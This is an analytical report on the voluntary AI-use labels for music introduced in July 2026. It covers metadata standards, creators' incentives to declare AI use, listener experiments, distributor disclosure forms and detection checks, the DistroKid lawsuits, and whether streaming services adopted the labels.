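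If the original message used ERN 3, the distributor also has to rebuild it in a version with AI fields, which requires information that ERN 3 didn't. In DDEX's example, ERN 3 allowed a record company to credit "John Williams" on two tracks without indicating whether it meant the guitarist or the film composer, but ERN 4 requires the company to identify each of them. For a large catalogue, somebody has to resolve thousands of such cases before dealing with the AI labels.

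Most of the history of recorded music predates generative AI, so a service could reasonably assume None for anything older than a certain date, although it would be relying on the release date that the sender supplied. Recordings from the last few years need more attention, and there are many of them. If volumes rose steadily between the figures Deezer has published, it received roughly 25 million fully AI-generated tracks between January 2025 and the launch of the labels on 10 July 2026. That estimate excludes human recordings that use some AI, like "Harbour Lights".

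Distributors would have to go back to the people who uploaded these tracks, some of whom have surely lost interest or changed their email address. Record companies can at least ask their own artists and producers, who may not remember. Few of the AI tracks ever find an audience, so it would make sense to start with the most played recent releases and leave the rest.

In the meantime, a service can make the gap less misleading if it has recorded the ERN version in which each track arrived. It can then distinguish senders who left the AI field empty from those whose version had no such field, and it could ask only the first group for an explanation.

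### Recording AI use while the music is made

Much of the loss occurs before the distributor sends anything, when someone tries to remember or find out what happened in the studio. One proposal is for the digital audio workstation, the software producers use to record, edit and mix, to log each use of AI as it occurs.

In August 2026, the music executive Andreea Gleeson argued in Music Business Worldwide for having the audio workstation record what goes into a track as it is made. As Venable summarises her argument, the industry is instead trying to reconstruct this information from the finished track. With a record from the workstation, streaming services and others would know who contributed and which AI models they used, and would have less need to infer it from the audio.

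DDEX already has a format, Recording Information Notification (RIN), that carries data about sessions and contributors from the studio to the companies that need it later. DDEX's *Data dictionaries* lists version 2.0 of RIN. Venable says AI adds new questions, including which model someone used, what kind of contribution it made, whether a singer consented to the use of their voice, and how much people changed the result. The music industry would still have to agree on which answers to record and how to express them.

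Sound Credit's product puts part of the idea into practice. A producer can mark any role on a recording as an AI contribution and select the tool, so the credits for "Harbour Lights" could name the program that made the choir. The software shows AI credits in a different style from human ones and leaves all-AI contributors out of royalty splits and union forms. The form is more convenient and better placed, but the producer still has to fill it in and can forget or omit the credit as before. The tool's name may also never leave the studio if the distributor's ERN message has no field for it.

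Automatic logging would help most on recordings like "Harbour Lights", where several honest people each know part of how the recording was made. The producer's software would log the AI tool when it created the choir, and the record company employee could find that entry months later without relying on anyone's memory. If the log also identified the choir as a backing part, a distributor could choose AI-Assisted with some confidence.

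The software can log only what happens inside it, though. Someone who generates a song on Suno's website can download the audio and import it into a workstation, where it may look like any other recording. They can also export a track from a logged session and open it in a new one with a clean history. Many uploaders of fully AI-generated music have no reason to use a workstation, because they can send the generator's output straight to a distributor. The proposal would make honest declarations more accurate but do little about the mass uploads that Deezer counts.

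Even with a perfect log, someone would still have to choose the label. If AI made eleven seconds of strings and repaired two words of the vocal, they would have to decide whether those were "expressive elements". Producers may also object to sending out a history of their working methods, including abandoned versions and borrowed ideas. Venable's list of unsettled questions includes what should be mandatory, optional or private, and what listeners and auditors should see. A workable arrangement might be for the artist or record company to keep the full log in case anyone disputes the label, and send only a short declaration to the distributor.

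## Why might creators not declare AI use, and what does a missing label then tell a listener?

A producer who has fully logged the AI choir on "Harbour Lights" can still leave the distributor's AI question blank. The July announcement included no reward for declaring AI use and no penalty for hiding it. The decision therefore depends mostly on how listeners and streaming services treat labelled tracks, and on the chance that someone discovers the AI use in an unlabelled one.

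*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) presents an economic model of whether creators declare AI use on platforms that require it and try to catch those who don't. In the model, viewers value content less once it has an AI label, and they punish a creator further if the platform exposes undeclared use.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a label would reduce a track's income by 10% and exposure would reduce it by 30%. Hiding the AI use then makes financial sense if the chance of exposure is below one in three. The July labels came with no checks, so anyone who expects even a small loss from the label is better off not declaring, unless they fear exposure through a leak or a streaming service's own detection software.

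Wu and colleagues also found that requiring creators to declare AI use leaves them worse off as a group, even when it benefits the platform. That is awkward for a voluntary scheme, which needs creators to cooperate.

### How much an AI label costs

In *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, a peer-reviewed paper published in March, Wu and Holmes (2026) tested whether people get less out of music when they think a computer composed it. They ran two experiments with 399 American adults in total. In the second, 300 people each heard eight short piano pieces. Four were by Beethoven, Mozart, Ravel and Ketèlbey, and the AI program AIVA had generated the other four using those as models. The screen showed "Composer: Human" or "Composer: AI" during each piece, and half of the labels were false.

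Participants imagined a story during 57% of the pieces labeled as human and 50% of those labeled as AI. On a six-point scale of how engaging the story was, the average ratings were 3.42 and 3.23, a small gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Who actually composed the piece made no significant difference, so a human musician whose work is labeled as AI by mistake could expect a similar loss.

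Wu and Holmes measured "engagement" by how vividly people imagined a story. They didn't measure whether anyone skipped a piece, replayed it or would have paid for it. The music was instrumental and rendered by software from digital scores, so there was no singer or band for a listener to care about. In two smaller, earlier experiments, they described the supposed composer at length instead of using only a label, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

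Experiments disagree on how much people like AI-labelled music. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) had 178 people rate 18 excerpts each, all AI-generated. One group knew this and gave an average rating of 2.88 out of 5. Another group, who thought they were hearing film soundtracks, gave 3.18. Controlling for personality and attitudes to AI reduced the gap to 0.21, which was no longer significant (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.43).

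Stammer and colleagues concluded that attitudes to AI largely explained the original gap. But they assigned people to the groups at random and asked about attitudes only after the music, so the label may have influenced those answers. The confidence interval also includes effects larger than the first one. But "film soundtrack" suggests more than human authorship, so the phrase itself may have raised the scores. The choice of generator mattered about twice as much as the label. Suno's tracks scored 0.59 higher than Stable Audio's.

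Hedrih (2025), in *An “AI” label fails to trigger negative bias*, describes a study in Singapore that found no penalty for songs labeled as AI. Suqi Chia and colleagues played 64 university students eight "happy and chill" pop songs made with Suno and attributed half of them to human composers. The students felt more happiness, interest, awe and energy during the songs with an AI label, but the label had little effect on whether they wanted to hear a song again or buy it. The sample was small and young, and the researchers had dropped 26 of the original 90 participants for inattention or for guessing the purpose. The study is reasonable evidence that the penalty isn't universal, but weak evidence that an AI label helps.

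Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe of the University of Dayton may have found why the results conflict. They found that 88% of people preferred human-made music in principle, but after listening for 60 seconds, people rated an AI song as highly when it was labelled AI as when it was labelled human. They were still 15–25% less willing to endorse the AI song, according to the University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026). "They like it, they just don't want to be seen liking it," Poe said. The abstract of their paper, *Liking Without Endorsing*, lists replaying and sharing a song among the behaviours that declined.

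Streaming services pay by the play, so replays and shares matter more to an uploader than a score out of five. In *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI*, Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) found that participants were, on average, more likely to want to hear the AI songs again than the human ones. Disclosing AI use reduced their desire to hear the songs again and the amount they would pay, mainly among pop listeners.

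An earlier experiment by the same economists used only electronic dance music and found no penalty for disclosure. In *AI composer bias* (2023), Shank and colleagues found that an AI label lowered ratings of classical music but not of electronic music. Stammer and colleagues saw no difference between genres, but their 178 participants were spread over 15 subgenres. A dance producer probably risks less by declaring AI use than a pop singer does.

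These experiments presented music as the work of either a person or an AI, so they give little idea of how much an AI-Assisted label would put listeners off. The nearest evidence comes from social media. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* reported that people engaged less with identical posts when they were labeled AI-generated or AI-enhanced. The effect was strongest for emotional content, which suggests that labels could also reduce engagement with songs.

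A label probably hurts most tracks at least a little, but none of these researchers tracked plays on a streaming service. A service could find out by showing the label to a random half of its users and comparing skips, replays and saves.

### What different uploaders have to gain or lose

The singer of "Harbour Lights" has little to be ashamed of. Nearly half of the people in the November Ipsos survey accepted AI in a favourite artist's production or mixing, and using it for a backing choir does not go much further. But a two-letter icon cannot show how little AI was used. TechRadar's *Apple Music is flagging AI slop before Spotify has even started* predicted that most listeners would assume a song tagged for a tiny amount of AI was entirely AI, and would skip it. This was one journalist's guess about Apple's tags, but it applies equally to the July icons, "AI" and "ai".

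Nobody outside the sessions is likely to discover the choir, since detection tools don't usually flag a human recording with some AI in it, so an unknown singer risks very little by leaving the form blank. A star has more to lose if a bandmate talks to a journalist. A star also has a reason to declare if the song might chart, because the principles IFPI announced in July require rights holders to signal AI use. The artist may not get to decide, though, and TechRadar thought record companies would be unwilling to risk their streaming numbers on an optional tag.

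Makers of openly AI music have little left to lose from a label, because their listeners already know how the music is made. Telisha "Nikki" Jones, a poet from Mississippi, uses Suno to turn her words into songs by an artificial R&B singer called Xania Monet. Michigan Public, citing Billboard, reported that the act got a multimillion-dollar deal with Hallwood Media. Curiosity also helps such acts. Wendel reports that 61% of streaming users in the November survey said they would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once, down five points in a year.

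A streaming service's response to the label could hurt these acts. Wendel announced in October that Deezer, which already keeps detected AI tracks out of recommendations, plans to let users exclude them from searches too before the end of 2026. In the November survey, 41% of streaming users wanted such a filter. Spotify has said it will label AI artists and keep them out of recommendations, according to *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026).

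Deezer uses its own detection to decide which AI music to exclude from recommendations, so an act gains nothing there by not declaring AI use. A service that relies on declarations excludes only the AI acts that declare themselves, so an act can stay in recommendations by not declaring.

YouTube, by contrast, says a disclosure label alone doesn't change how it recommends a video or whether the video can earn money, according to Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos* (2026). Creators still have to worry about how viewers will react to the label.

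People who pass AI music off as human are partly selling the belief that a person made it. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), 32 of the 34 participants who preferred an AI-generated calm piece thought that a person had composed it. They may have preferred it because they believed this, or the preference may have led them to the belief. Either way, a truthful label would have contradicted what those 32 participants believed.

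Some creators deceive listeners by inventing an artist or passing their music off as a real artist's. When the dance song "I Run" spread on TikTok in October 2025, fans insisted that the singer was the British R&B artist Jorja Smith, according to The A.V. Club's *The only thing worse than bad AI music is good AI music*.

Direct impersonation is common. By March 2026, Sony Music had asked streaming services to take down more than 135,000 songs by fraudsters who used AI to imitate its artists, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*. The same article described Murphy Campbell, a North Carolina folk musician who found AI-cloned covers of her songs on her own Spotify profile. Declaring the AI would draw attention to the deception and still not give an impersonator the right to use her profile, so these uploaders will declare it only if they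 expect a service to catch them.

### Uploads for bots

An AI label doesn't stop bots from playing a song. Deezer (2026) reported that up to 85% of plays of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% of plays across its whole catalogue. The percentage varied from month to month, and 85% was the peak. In November 2025, Deezer had put the figure at up to 70%, according to Music Business Worldwide's *50,000 AI tracks flood Deezer daily*. Deezer published the higher figure in the press release announcing that its detection software was for sale, so it had a commercial reason to emphasise the problem.

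Deezer also says that most AI music on its service is uploaded to commit fraud. The 85% figure isn't enough to establish this, because it is a share of plays, not of tracks or uploaders. A few fraudsters with many bots could account for nearly all the fake plays.

Most fake plays on Deezer went to music that wasn't AI-generated. Deezer judged 8% of all plays fraudulent. If AI tracks had 3% of all plays, the top of Deezer's range, and 85% of those were fake, they would account for about 2.6% of all plays, or around a third of the fraudulent ones. Some of the demand for fake plays comes from musicians, since companies sell bot plays to them as a way to grow their brand, according to WIPO.

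A fraudster who uses bots to play AI tracks gains nothing by declaring the AI. A label wouldn't reduce the number of bot plays, but thousands of self-declared AI tracks from one account would be an obvious place for a streaming service to look for fraud. If the service found the bots, having declared the AI wouldn't protect the fraudster's royalties.

Fraudsters who already break the rules on fake plays have no reason to follow a voluntary rule on declaring AI use, so a service has to examine the plays, accounts or audio to stop their uploads. According to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*, Deezer announced in July that it would delete fully AI-generated tracks promoted with fake plays, as well as those that nobody has played for at least six months.

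### How often people declare

No streaming service, distributor or trade body seems to have published the share of AI tracks that uploaders declare. Without that figure, nobody can tell how strongly these incentives affect whether uploaders declare AI use.

YouTube's experience with video is the closest comparison. In late 2023, it announced that creators would have to declare realistic AI-made footage. In May 2026, it began adding the label itself when its software finds significant photorealistic AI use and the creator hasn't said whether the video contains any. YouTube said it wanted the process to be "more seamless and reliable". It presumably wouldn't have built the system if nearly all creators had been declaring their AI use, but it didn't say what share of them had.

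The YouTube rules also show how people might adapt to labels. As Music Business Worldwide pointed out, photorealistic AI music videos get the prominent label and animated ones don't, so artists have a reason to choose animation. Similarly, under the July labels, an uploader could choose AI-Assisted for a track that should be AI-Generated. The uploader would look honest while avoiding the stronger label, and the vague definitions would make the choice hard to challenge.

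### What a missing label tells a listener

Spotify warns users of its AI credits that "the absence of a credit doesn't mean AI wasn't used". How much a missing label does tell them depends on two numbers, the share of tracks that are AI (s) and the share of AI tracks that people declare (d). If nobody labels a human track as AI, then

chance that an unlabelled track is AI = s(1 − d) / (1 − sd)

The share of unlabelled tracks that are AI-generated is the number of undeclared AI tracks divided by the number of all unlabelled tracks. Suppose 1,000 tracks arrive at Deezer and 440 are fully AI-generated, the same share as in April 2026. If people declare half of those 440, the other 220 are among 780 unlabelled tracks, so 28% of the unlabelled tracks are AI-generated.

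The table repeats the calculation for other declaration rates and for listening. The listening column uses 0.5% as the AI share of plays, the upper limit Apple gave in April. In that column, d is the share of AI plays that go to declared tracks.

| Share declared (d) | Chance that an unlabelled new track is AI (s = 44%) | Chance that an unlabelled play is AI (s = 0.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44% | 0.5% |
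| 20% | 39% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 28% | 0.25% |
| 90% | 7% | 0.05% |

The 44% column applies to someone who picks at random from a day's deliveries, which is roughly what a playlist editor does when looking through unknown new releases. If people declared only a fifth of AI tracks, the editor would learn very little from a missing label, because it would lower the chance that a track is AI only from 44% to 39%. Even if they declared 90%, one unlabelled track in 14 would be AI.

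The 0.5% column applies to a random play on Apple Music. A person listening to well-known songs can be almost certain that an unlabelled one isn't fully AI-generated, but the labels add little to that certainty. With no labelling scheme, 199 in 200 plays would be of music that isn't fully AI-generated. At a declaration rate of 20%, the figure for unlabelled plays is 249 in 250.

Most people who wonder about a track are somewhere between these cases. They have usually noticed something odd, such as a band with no concerts and six albums in a year. By the same formula, a missing label multiplies their odds that the track is AI by 1 − d, where d is the share of AI tracks that creators declare. Someone who started at 50% would drop to 44% if creators declare a fifth of AI tracks, and to 9% if they declare nine-tenths.

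This rule is too optimistic for suspicious tracks because the declaration rate, d, varies between uploaders. Someone who invents a biography for a band probably wants to hide the AI use. If such people never declare it, d is zero for their tracks, and a missing label should not reassure the listener at all.

Fraud also limits the overall declaration rate. If Deezer is right that most AI tracks are uploaded for fraud, and fraudsters don't declare AI use, d stays below 50% even if every other uploader does. The chance that an unlabelled new track is AI would then be above 28%.

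Neither column covers tracks like "Harbour Lights", for which there is no estimate of s. A missing label is probably even weaker evidence about partial AI use, since the artist has less to fear from detection.

As the Ipsos test suggested, listeners can't easily make up for a missing label by listening closely. In *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), listeners did no better than guessing when a human song and an AI song were paired at random. They could tell the two apart when the songs were very similar, but streaming services don't supply a similar human song for comparison.

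People may still trust unlabelled tracks more than they should. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an "implied truth effect" in research on disputed content. When only some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible, even after the labelling policy is explained to them. But a 2023 study of news labels, summarised by Wu, Zhang and Mehra, found no such effect for unlabelled misinformation.

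If the effect does occur with music, a scheme in which few creators declare AI use would help the people it is meant to expose. Their unlabeled songs would appear alongside labeled ones, and would seem more likely to be human-made than before the scheme existed.

Asking about AI use on every track would reduce the ambiguity. In May 2026 the music supervisor Frederic Schindler proposed a "Music Facts" label, modelled on nutrition labels, with "AI Generated" as one of four mandatory categories of origin. Under his proposal, a person who wanted to hide AI use would have to make a false statement, whereas the July labels let them hide it by saying nothing, which feels less dishonest and is harder to punish.

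### The case for declarations

Supporters of declarations can reply that only the people who made a track, such as the producer of "Harbour Lights", can reliably report partial AI use. YouTube still requires creators to declare realistic AI use even though it now also uses software to look for it. This is a strong argument for asking creators, but it doesn't make their answers reliable, because nobody else can expose a false answer when only the producer knows how the track was made.

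Most experiments suggest that artists who disclose AI use will lose trust, at least at first, rather than gain it for being honest. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use reduced trust, whether or not people already suspected it. But fans who have followed a musician for years may forgive an AI-generated choir more readily if she tells them about it than if they read about it elsewhere. Experiments with unfamiliar music and made-up composers can't test this.

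The benefit to other musicians is easier to support. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment in which people read identical Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. They trusted the profiles attributed to AI less, but only when they believed the set mixed human and AI writing. Streaming services now offer a mixture of human and AI music.

Suspecting that music is AI-made also seems to weaken people's response to it. Stammer and colleagues told a third group that they would hear both human and AI music and asked them to guess which was which. These listeners gave an average rating of 2.87, almost the same as the group who knew that all the music was AI. In Wu and Holmes's first experiment, people imagined fewer stories during the pieces they attributed to a computer, even though human composers wrote all the music.

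If nearly everyone declared, human musicians would escape much of that suspicion. Friedrichsen and colleagues argue that a significant share of royalties could keep going to skilled musicians if listeners can easily find music they know is human-made. But the uploader who declares bears the cost, while most of the benefit goes to musicians who used no AI, so uploaders who look only at their own income will declare too little.

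Supporters also argue that habits can form before anyone enforces a rule. When Apple introduced its optional tags in March, it called proper tagging "the first step" towards giving the industry the data it needs for AI policies. Five months later it made the tags compulsory. Record companies and established artists deal with the same services for years, so they have reason to follow a norm once their competitors do. The norm would also make it harder for an artist to plead ignorance when somebody exposes an undeclared AI vocal.

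Streaming services could encourage creators to declare AI use by penalizing undeclared AI more harshly than declared AI. In the invented example at the start, where a label cost 10% of a track's income, creators earned more by hiding AI use unless the chance of exposure was above one in three. If a service took away all the income from tracks on which it detected undeclared AI, creators would earn more by declaring once that chance was above one in ten. The service would need to be very sure of its detection software before imposing such a penalty.

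## Do distributors and record companies ask about AI, and do they check the answers?

When a song is released without a record company, the distributor is the last company in direct contact with the uploader. It can ask about AI use more easily than any company further along the chain, and it can hold the track back until the uploader answers. Spotify, for instance, accepts AI credits from artists only through certain distributors.

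DistroKid is by far the most important distributor. It says it delivers about 40% of all new music worldwide, for more than four million artists (Boles, 2026, *DistroKid moves to dismiss Universal Music's AI slop suit*). Court filings described in *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music* (Houghton, 2026) show that it sent nearly 12 million tracks to one major streaming service in six months, or roughly 65,000 a day. That was more than half of everything the service received.

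DistroKid's share of AI music may be higher still. According to Boles, 75.8% of 1,551 AI-made tracks that people submitted to a chart in early 2026 came through DistroKid. People who enter a chart want attention, so the sample probably misses most of those who upload in bulk for bots to play.

### What the upload forms ask

In June 2026 DistroKid's help page said that artists had to add an AI credit if AI had generated vocals, instruments, lyrics or the composition. Pitch correction and AI mixing or mastering needed no credit. stvdio, a newsletter that compared 15 distributors, lists the disclosure as compulsory. But Music In Africa's *DistroKid introduces AI disclosure process for new music uploads* reported that the AI questions covered only new uploads and that DistroKid relied on artists' answers instead of detection software. The help page mentioned no penalty for a false answer.

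DistroKid introduced the questions after a test with Spotify. Spotify advises distributors to ask in a "neutral and supportive tone", calls disclosure optional and doesn't require distributors to update older tracks. It accepts a credit only for a role that AI performed entirely. The producer of "Harbour Lights" could credit the AI choir as a vocalist, but a human vocal with a few AI-repaired lines wouldn't qualify.

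In August 2026 TuneCore, which belongs to the French company Believe, accepted music made with generative AI only if the model had been trained on fully licensed music, however small the AI contribution. It named one approved tool, Google's Flow Music, and its policy didn't mention an AI question on the upload form or the July labels. Universal and Sony are suing Suno over its training data, so a Suno user would presumably have to hide the tool to release music made with it through TuneCore. The July labels wouldn't help TuneCore enforce its rule, because neither shows which tool was used.

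CD Baby's position is less clear. According to stvdio, it bans generative AI except in production work such as mixing and mastering. That would rule out "Harbour Lights" and leave CD Baby with no use for either July label. Yet CD Baby's *August Partner Platform Updates* told artists to document any uses of AI in their music, which is hard to reconcile with a ban that broad. It also described the coalition's July proposal but did not say that CD Baby's form would use it.

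RouteNote and iMusician also only explained the July labels to their customers. RouteNote wrote in July that artists and distributors could become increasingly responsible for accurate declarations. In August, after Apple made its own AI tags compulsory, RouteNote advised artists to keep track of their AI use and report it accurately. iMusician didn't say whether it would collect the data needed for the AI labels.

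Some smaller distributors have more demanding forms. LabelGrid requires answers about the recording, composition and artwork, according to its guide *AI-Generated Content*, which was current in November 2026. ONErpm makes artists choose between four levels of AI use, from none to fully generated. Catapult's *First Distributor to Integrate AI Disclosure Directly into the Album Submission Form* describes compulsory questions about the cover art, recording, composition and artist's identity. LANDR also requires disclosure, and Identity Music's *AI Music* tells artists to select an "Includes AI" option for tracks with AI-generated elements.

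| Distributor | Date of the information | Question about AI | Stated consequence of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistroKid | June 2026 | Yes, apparently compulsory | None |
| TuneCore | August 2026 | None mentioned | None, but it refuses music from unlicensed models |
| CD Baby | August 2026 | None mentioned | None |
| RouteNote | August 2026 | None described | None |
| iMusician | After 10 July 2026 | None described | None |
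| LabelGrid | November 2026 | Compulsory, four levels | Blocked release or takedown |
| Identity Music | 17 February 2026 | Compulsory if the track has AI-generated parts | Release returned to the artist |
| LANDR | June 2026 | Compulsory | None, but it may ask for proof of rights |
| ONErpm | Undated | Compulsory, four levels | None |
| Catapult | Undated | Compulsory | Possible removal from streaming services |

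None of these companies describes a form that uses the July definitions. The information from DistroKid, Identity Music and LANDR is older than the labels, so it proves little. LabelGrid is better evidence because it was still using its own four levels four months after the labels launched.

Some forms do use the phrase "AI-assisted", but not in the sense of the July label. Identity Music uses it for music that people composed and performed and then mixed or mastered with AI. ONErpm uses it when AI suggests ideas or helps with tasks such as noise reduction. Most such tracks probably need no July label. Both companies would class "Harbour Lights" as partially AI-generated, although it should get the July AI-Assisted label. They would class a human band with an AI lead singer the same way, although the July definitions call that AI-Generated. If either distributor passed on its existing "AI-assisted"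 answers as July labels, it would label the wrong recordings.

### What an honest answer costs

An honest answer can reduce the number of services a track reaches. If an artist tells LabelGrid that AI generated a recording entirely, LabelGrid won't deliver it to YouTube Music, TikTok, Facebook, Instagram or iHeartRadio, among others. If the artist says that AI generated "material portions", LabelGrid excludes only iHeartRadio. Someone whose recording was generated entirely by Suno can therefore keep most of these services by claiming that AI generated only portions of it.

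LANDR limits each subscriber to 12 AI-generated songs a month, so subscribers who have reached the limit have a reason not to declare another. Identity Music refuses fully AI-generated tracks. These rules may keep out some bulk uploads, but without detection they penalise only uploaders who declare their AI use truthfully. ONErpm avoids this problem by calling its declaration "informational only" and paying the same royalties whatever the answer, although it warns artists that the rules could change.

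Even a correct declaration may never reach the streaming service. LabelGrid says most services' delivery systems can't carry one yet, and neither can its own connection to Spotify. LabelGrid does send declarations to Deezer, Apple Music and YouTube Music, so YouTube evidently has some way of receiving them, despite the older message formats it lists. Apple receives nothing when the artist chooses "minor" AI help or none, so it can't tell those two answers apart.

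### When a scan contradicts the answer

LabelGrid explains most precisely what happens when an artist's answer doesn't match its software's result. It checks the audio of each track for signs of AI generation. If the artist has declared that AI gave minor help or made material portions of the track, but the software finds that the recording is likely AI-generated, LabelGrid blocks the release. The artist can then change the answer to "entirely generated with AI" or ask a reviewer to check the track.

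LabelGrid doesn't correct the answer itself because its software estimates how likely it is that AI made the recording, not how much of it AI made. This limit is sensible because a high score can't distinguish a Suno song from a human recording with several AI instruments, so the company still needs the artist to explain. The guide doesn't describe what happens when an artist answers "No generative AI" and the software disagrees, although that is the most obvious kind of false declaration.

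Identity Music scans every track and returns a release if the scan finds AI that the artist hasn't declared. Artists who declare AI have to name the tool and say whether they had a free or paid account, since some tools don't allow commercial use of what they produce. Artists who deny using it may have to send a screen recording of the project in their audio workstation. Identity Music acknowledges that its scanning tools aren't foolproof and sometimes flag human music.

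A project file is fairly good evidence because it would show the separate vocal and instrument parts of "Harbour Lights". But those parts could be imported AI audio, and a musician who recorded a live take on a phone may have no project file.

Ditto Music asks artists who want to appeal an AI flag for evidence of a real career, such as long-standing social media accounts, live footage or press coverage, along with project files, demos or film of the work in progress, according to its *My release was flagged as AI-generated. How do I prove it isn't?* It promises to review the evidence within seven days. Providing this evidence is easier for a band that has toured for years than for a teenager releasing a first song, who has no press coverage and perhaps no concerts, and would have to rely on the project files.

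Other companies say less about their checks. LANDR says it uses "state of the art detection technology" to flag AI songs, but doesn't explain how it handles disagreements with artists. Offstep, another distributor with a four-level question, says only that it may compare the answers with automated audio analysis. TuneCore's sister business, TuneCore Publishing, runs AI detection across the songs it administers, but this checks the songwriting, not the recordings that TuneCore delivers. None of these companies names its detection tool, so outsiders can't look up how often it makes mistakes.

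DistroKid evidently has such software too. In October 2026 Universal and Sony asked a court in Manhattan to make DistroKid disclose how many tracks its AI detection software analysed each month, how many it flagged and what royalties those tracks earned. Houghton reported that the two companies want the figures for their case against Suno, to show that AI music harms the market for human recordings. DistroKid said it would continue to cooperate with the legal process.

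The same records could help show how often people declare AI use. DistroKid has both the uploaders' answers and its detection software's results, so it could calculate how many of the flagged tracks came with an AI credit. The labels' request, as Houghton describes it, doesn't include that comparison. The result would be approximate because of detection errors, but it would cover a very large part of the world's new music.

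### What distributors gain from letting tracks through

Distributors have mixed incentives to check what they deliver. Universal sued DistroKid in Delaware federal court on 15 September 2026, as reported in Law360's *UMG Says DistroKid Is Copyright-Infringing 'AI-Slop Pipeline'*, whose title quotes the complaint's description of the company. Universal accused DistroKid of flooding streaming services with undisclosed AI tracks while claiming to oppose them, and of distributing altered copies of Universal's recordings. It said the suit was not about clearly labelled AI music.

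On 4 December DistroKid asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Boles, it argued that it has no reason to welcome bad actors because it charges a flat fee and earns nothing from extra uploads. That is true of extra uploads from an existing customer, but unlimited uploads for a flat fee are an especially good deal for someone with thousands of songs to release, and every such customer pays a subscription. The flat fee also gives DistroKid little reason to check tracks, because checking each one costs money and extra uploads bring in no income to cover it.

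Universal also alleges that DistroKid tolerates unauthorised uploads because a bigger catalogue raises the company's value, as Houghton reported in *UMG Sues DistroKid For Alleged AI 'Slop' and Copyright Theft* (2026). The private equity firm CVC agreed in July to buy a majority stake in DistroKid, in a deal Houghton put at $2 billion. The timing makes the motive plausible, but Universal hasn't proved it. DistroKid calls the claim that it lacks adequate filtering "flat-out wrong".

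A distributor that takes a share of royalties has a different conflict of interest. It has to pay to deliver the many AI tracks that nobody plays and earns nothing from them, so it should be glad to reject them. But it profits from tracks with many plays, including undetected bot plays, which makes suspicious uploads harder to refuse when they bring in money.

DistroKid tried to turn this argument against Universal, saying that Universal would gain more than a distributor from inflated streaming numbers because it has about 35% of the recorded music market. That doesn't follow if royalties come from a fixed pool. Suppose Universal's recordings get 35 of every 100 plays, and bots add five plays of other people's tracks. Universal's share of the same pool falls from 35% to about 33%. Universal would gain only if the bots played its own recordings or brought new money into the pool.

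Streaming services can, however, give distributors a reason to check. Apple's *Measuring Impact*, a guide for companies that deliver music, says Apple detects songs made on AI platforms and automatically removes any whose plays are mostly manipulated. A distributor that takes a commission then loses its income from the song, while one that charges a flat fee loses much less unless the customer leaves. The rule doesn't affect undeclared AI songs whose plays are mostly genuine.

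Some distributors also joined the Streaming Integrity Initiative, which IFPI launched in September 2026 to fight fraud. Its members agreed to verify uploaders' identities and to check music for copyright infringement, misuse of metadata and "AI-related risks" before delivering it. Houghton (2026), in *IFPI unites CD Baby, Sony, UMG & More To Fight AI Streams*, listed 24 supporters, including the three major record companies, CD Baby, RouteNote and Ditto. DistroKid, Believe, TuneCore, ONErpm and LANDR were not listed, although some of them belong to an older anti-fraud alliance.

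The initiative's five commitments don't include asking uploaders for one of the AI labels, which IFPI had announced only two months earlier, in July. Including this could have been useful, because identity checks would make it harder for someone with a banned account to return under another name, and so would make a penalty for false declarations a stronger deterrent.

Pressure on distributors can hurt honest musicians too. In the weeks after Universal sued, artists complained that DistroKid had removed their songs without warning. One musician, McGwire, lost six, including one accused of sampling a recording released two years after it, according to Houghton (2026), in *DistroKid Takedown Wave Hits Indie Artists After UMG Lawsuit*. DistroKid said Universal's claims had affected "a very small number of recordings". These disputes were about copyright, not undeclared AI, but a distributor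 that fears punishment for undeclared AI could also remove songs wrongly because of a faulty scan.

### Do record companies label their own releases?

Record companies can ask their artists and producers about AI use before a release, and some ask earlier. LabelRadar, a service for sending demos to record companies, requires musicians to disclose AI use. Its *Generative AI Submission Policy* warns that companies may reject tracks made mostly by AI because the copyright is uncertain.

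It is unclear whether Universal, Sony, Warner or the large independents pass such information on as July labels. ArtistDirect's *RIAA and IFPI Launch Voluntary AI-Labeling System for Music Tracks* (2026) names the trade bodies behind the scheme but no record company that had promised to label its own releases. The later articles by CD Baby, RouteNote and iMusician don't name such a company either, nor do they name any track that carries a July label. That is weak evidence that no labelled release exists, since a record company could have started without announcing it, and listeners wouldn't see the label until a streaming service displayed it.

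The major companies have a reason to label their own AI-assisted music first. They want DistroKid's customers to declare AI use, and Universal treats clearly labelled AI music as acceptable in its lawsuit. A Universal single with the AI-Assisted icon would show independent musicians that the icon doesn't imply fraud.

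## Did Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube Music and Amazon Music take up the labels?

Listeners would see the AI-Assisted icon on a Universal single only if a streaming service agreed to display it. As of early December 2026, none of the four services seems to have announced plans to do so. Spotify, Apple Music and YouTube Music have introduced or promised their own AI labels, with different names and different rules about how much AI use counts. Amazon Music had announced no AI label by late August.

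All four companies belong to DIMA, which in July welcomed the prospect of better AI metadata but did not commit its members to the labels. Its president, Graham Davies, placed the responsibility on suppliers, saying that DIMA's members "rely on industry partners" to get such information to fans. The Next Web took the statement to mean that the services were open to supporting the proposal, which seems fair.

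Suno also responded, according to Hypebot's *New AI Labeling Standard for Music Draws Support* (2026). It said that transparency was important and that artists, rights holders, distributors and streaming services, rather than AI developers, should decide together how to show AI use to listeners.

Streaming services and distributors therefore each had a reason to wait for the other. A service could argue that labels would mislead people until record companies and distributors supplied reliable data, and a distributor could argue that there was little point in collecting data no service would display. Both arguments are reasonable, and the July plan had no date or commitment that would have forced either side to go first.

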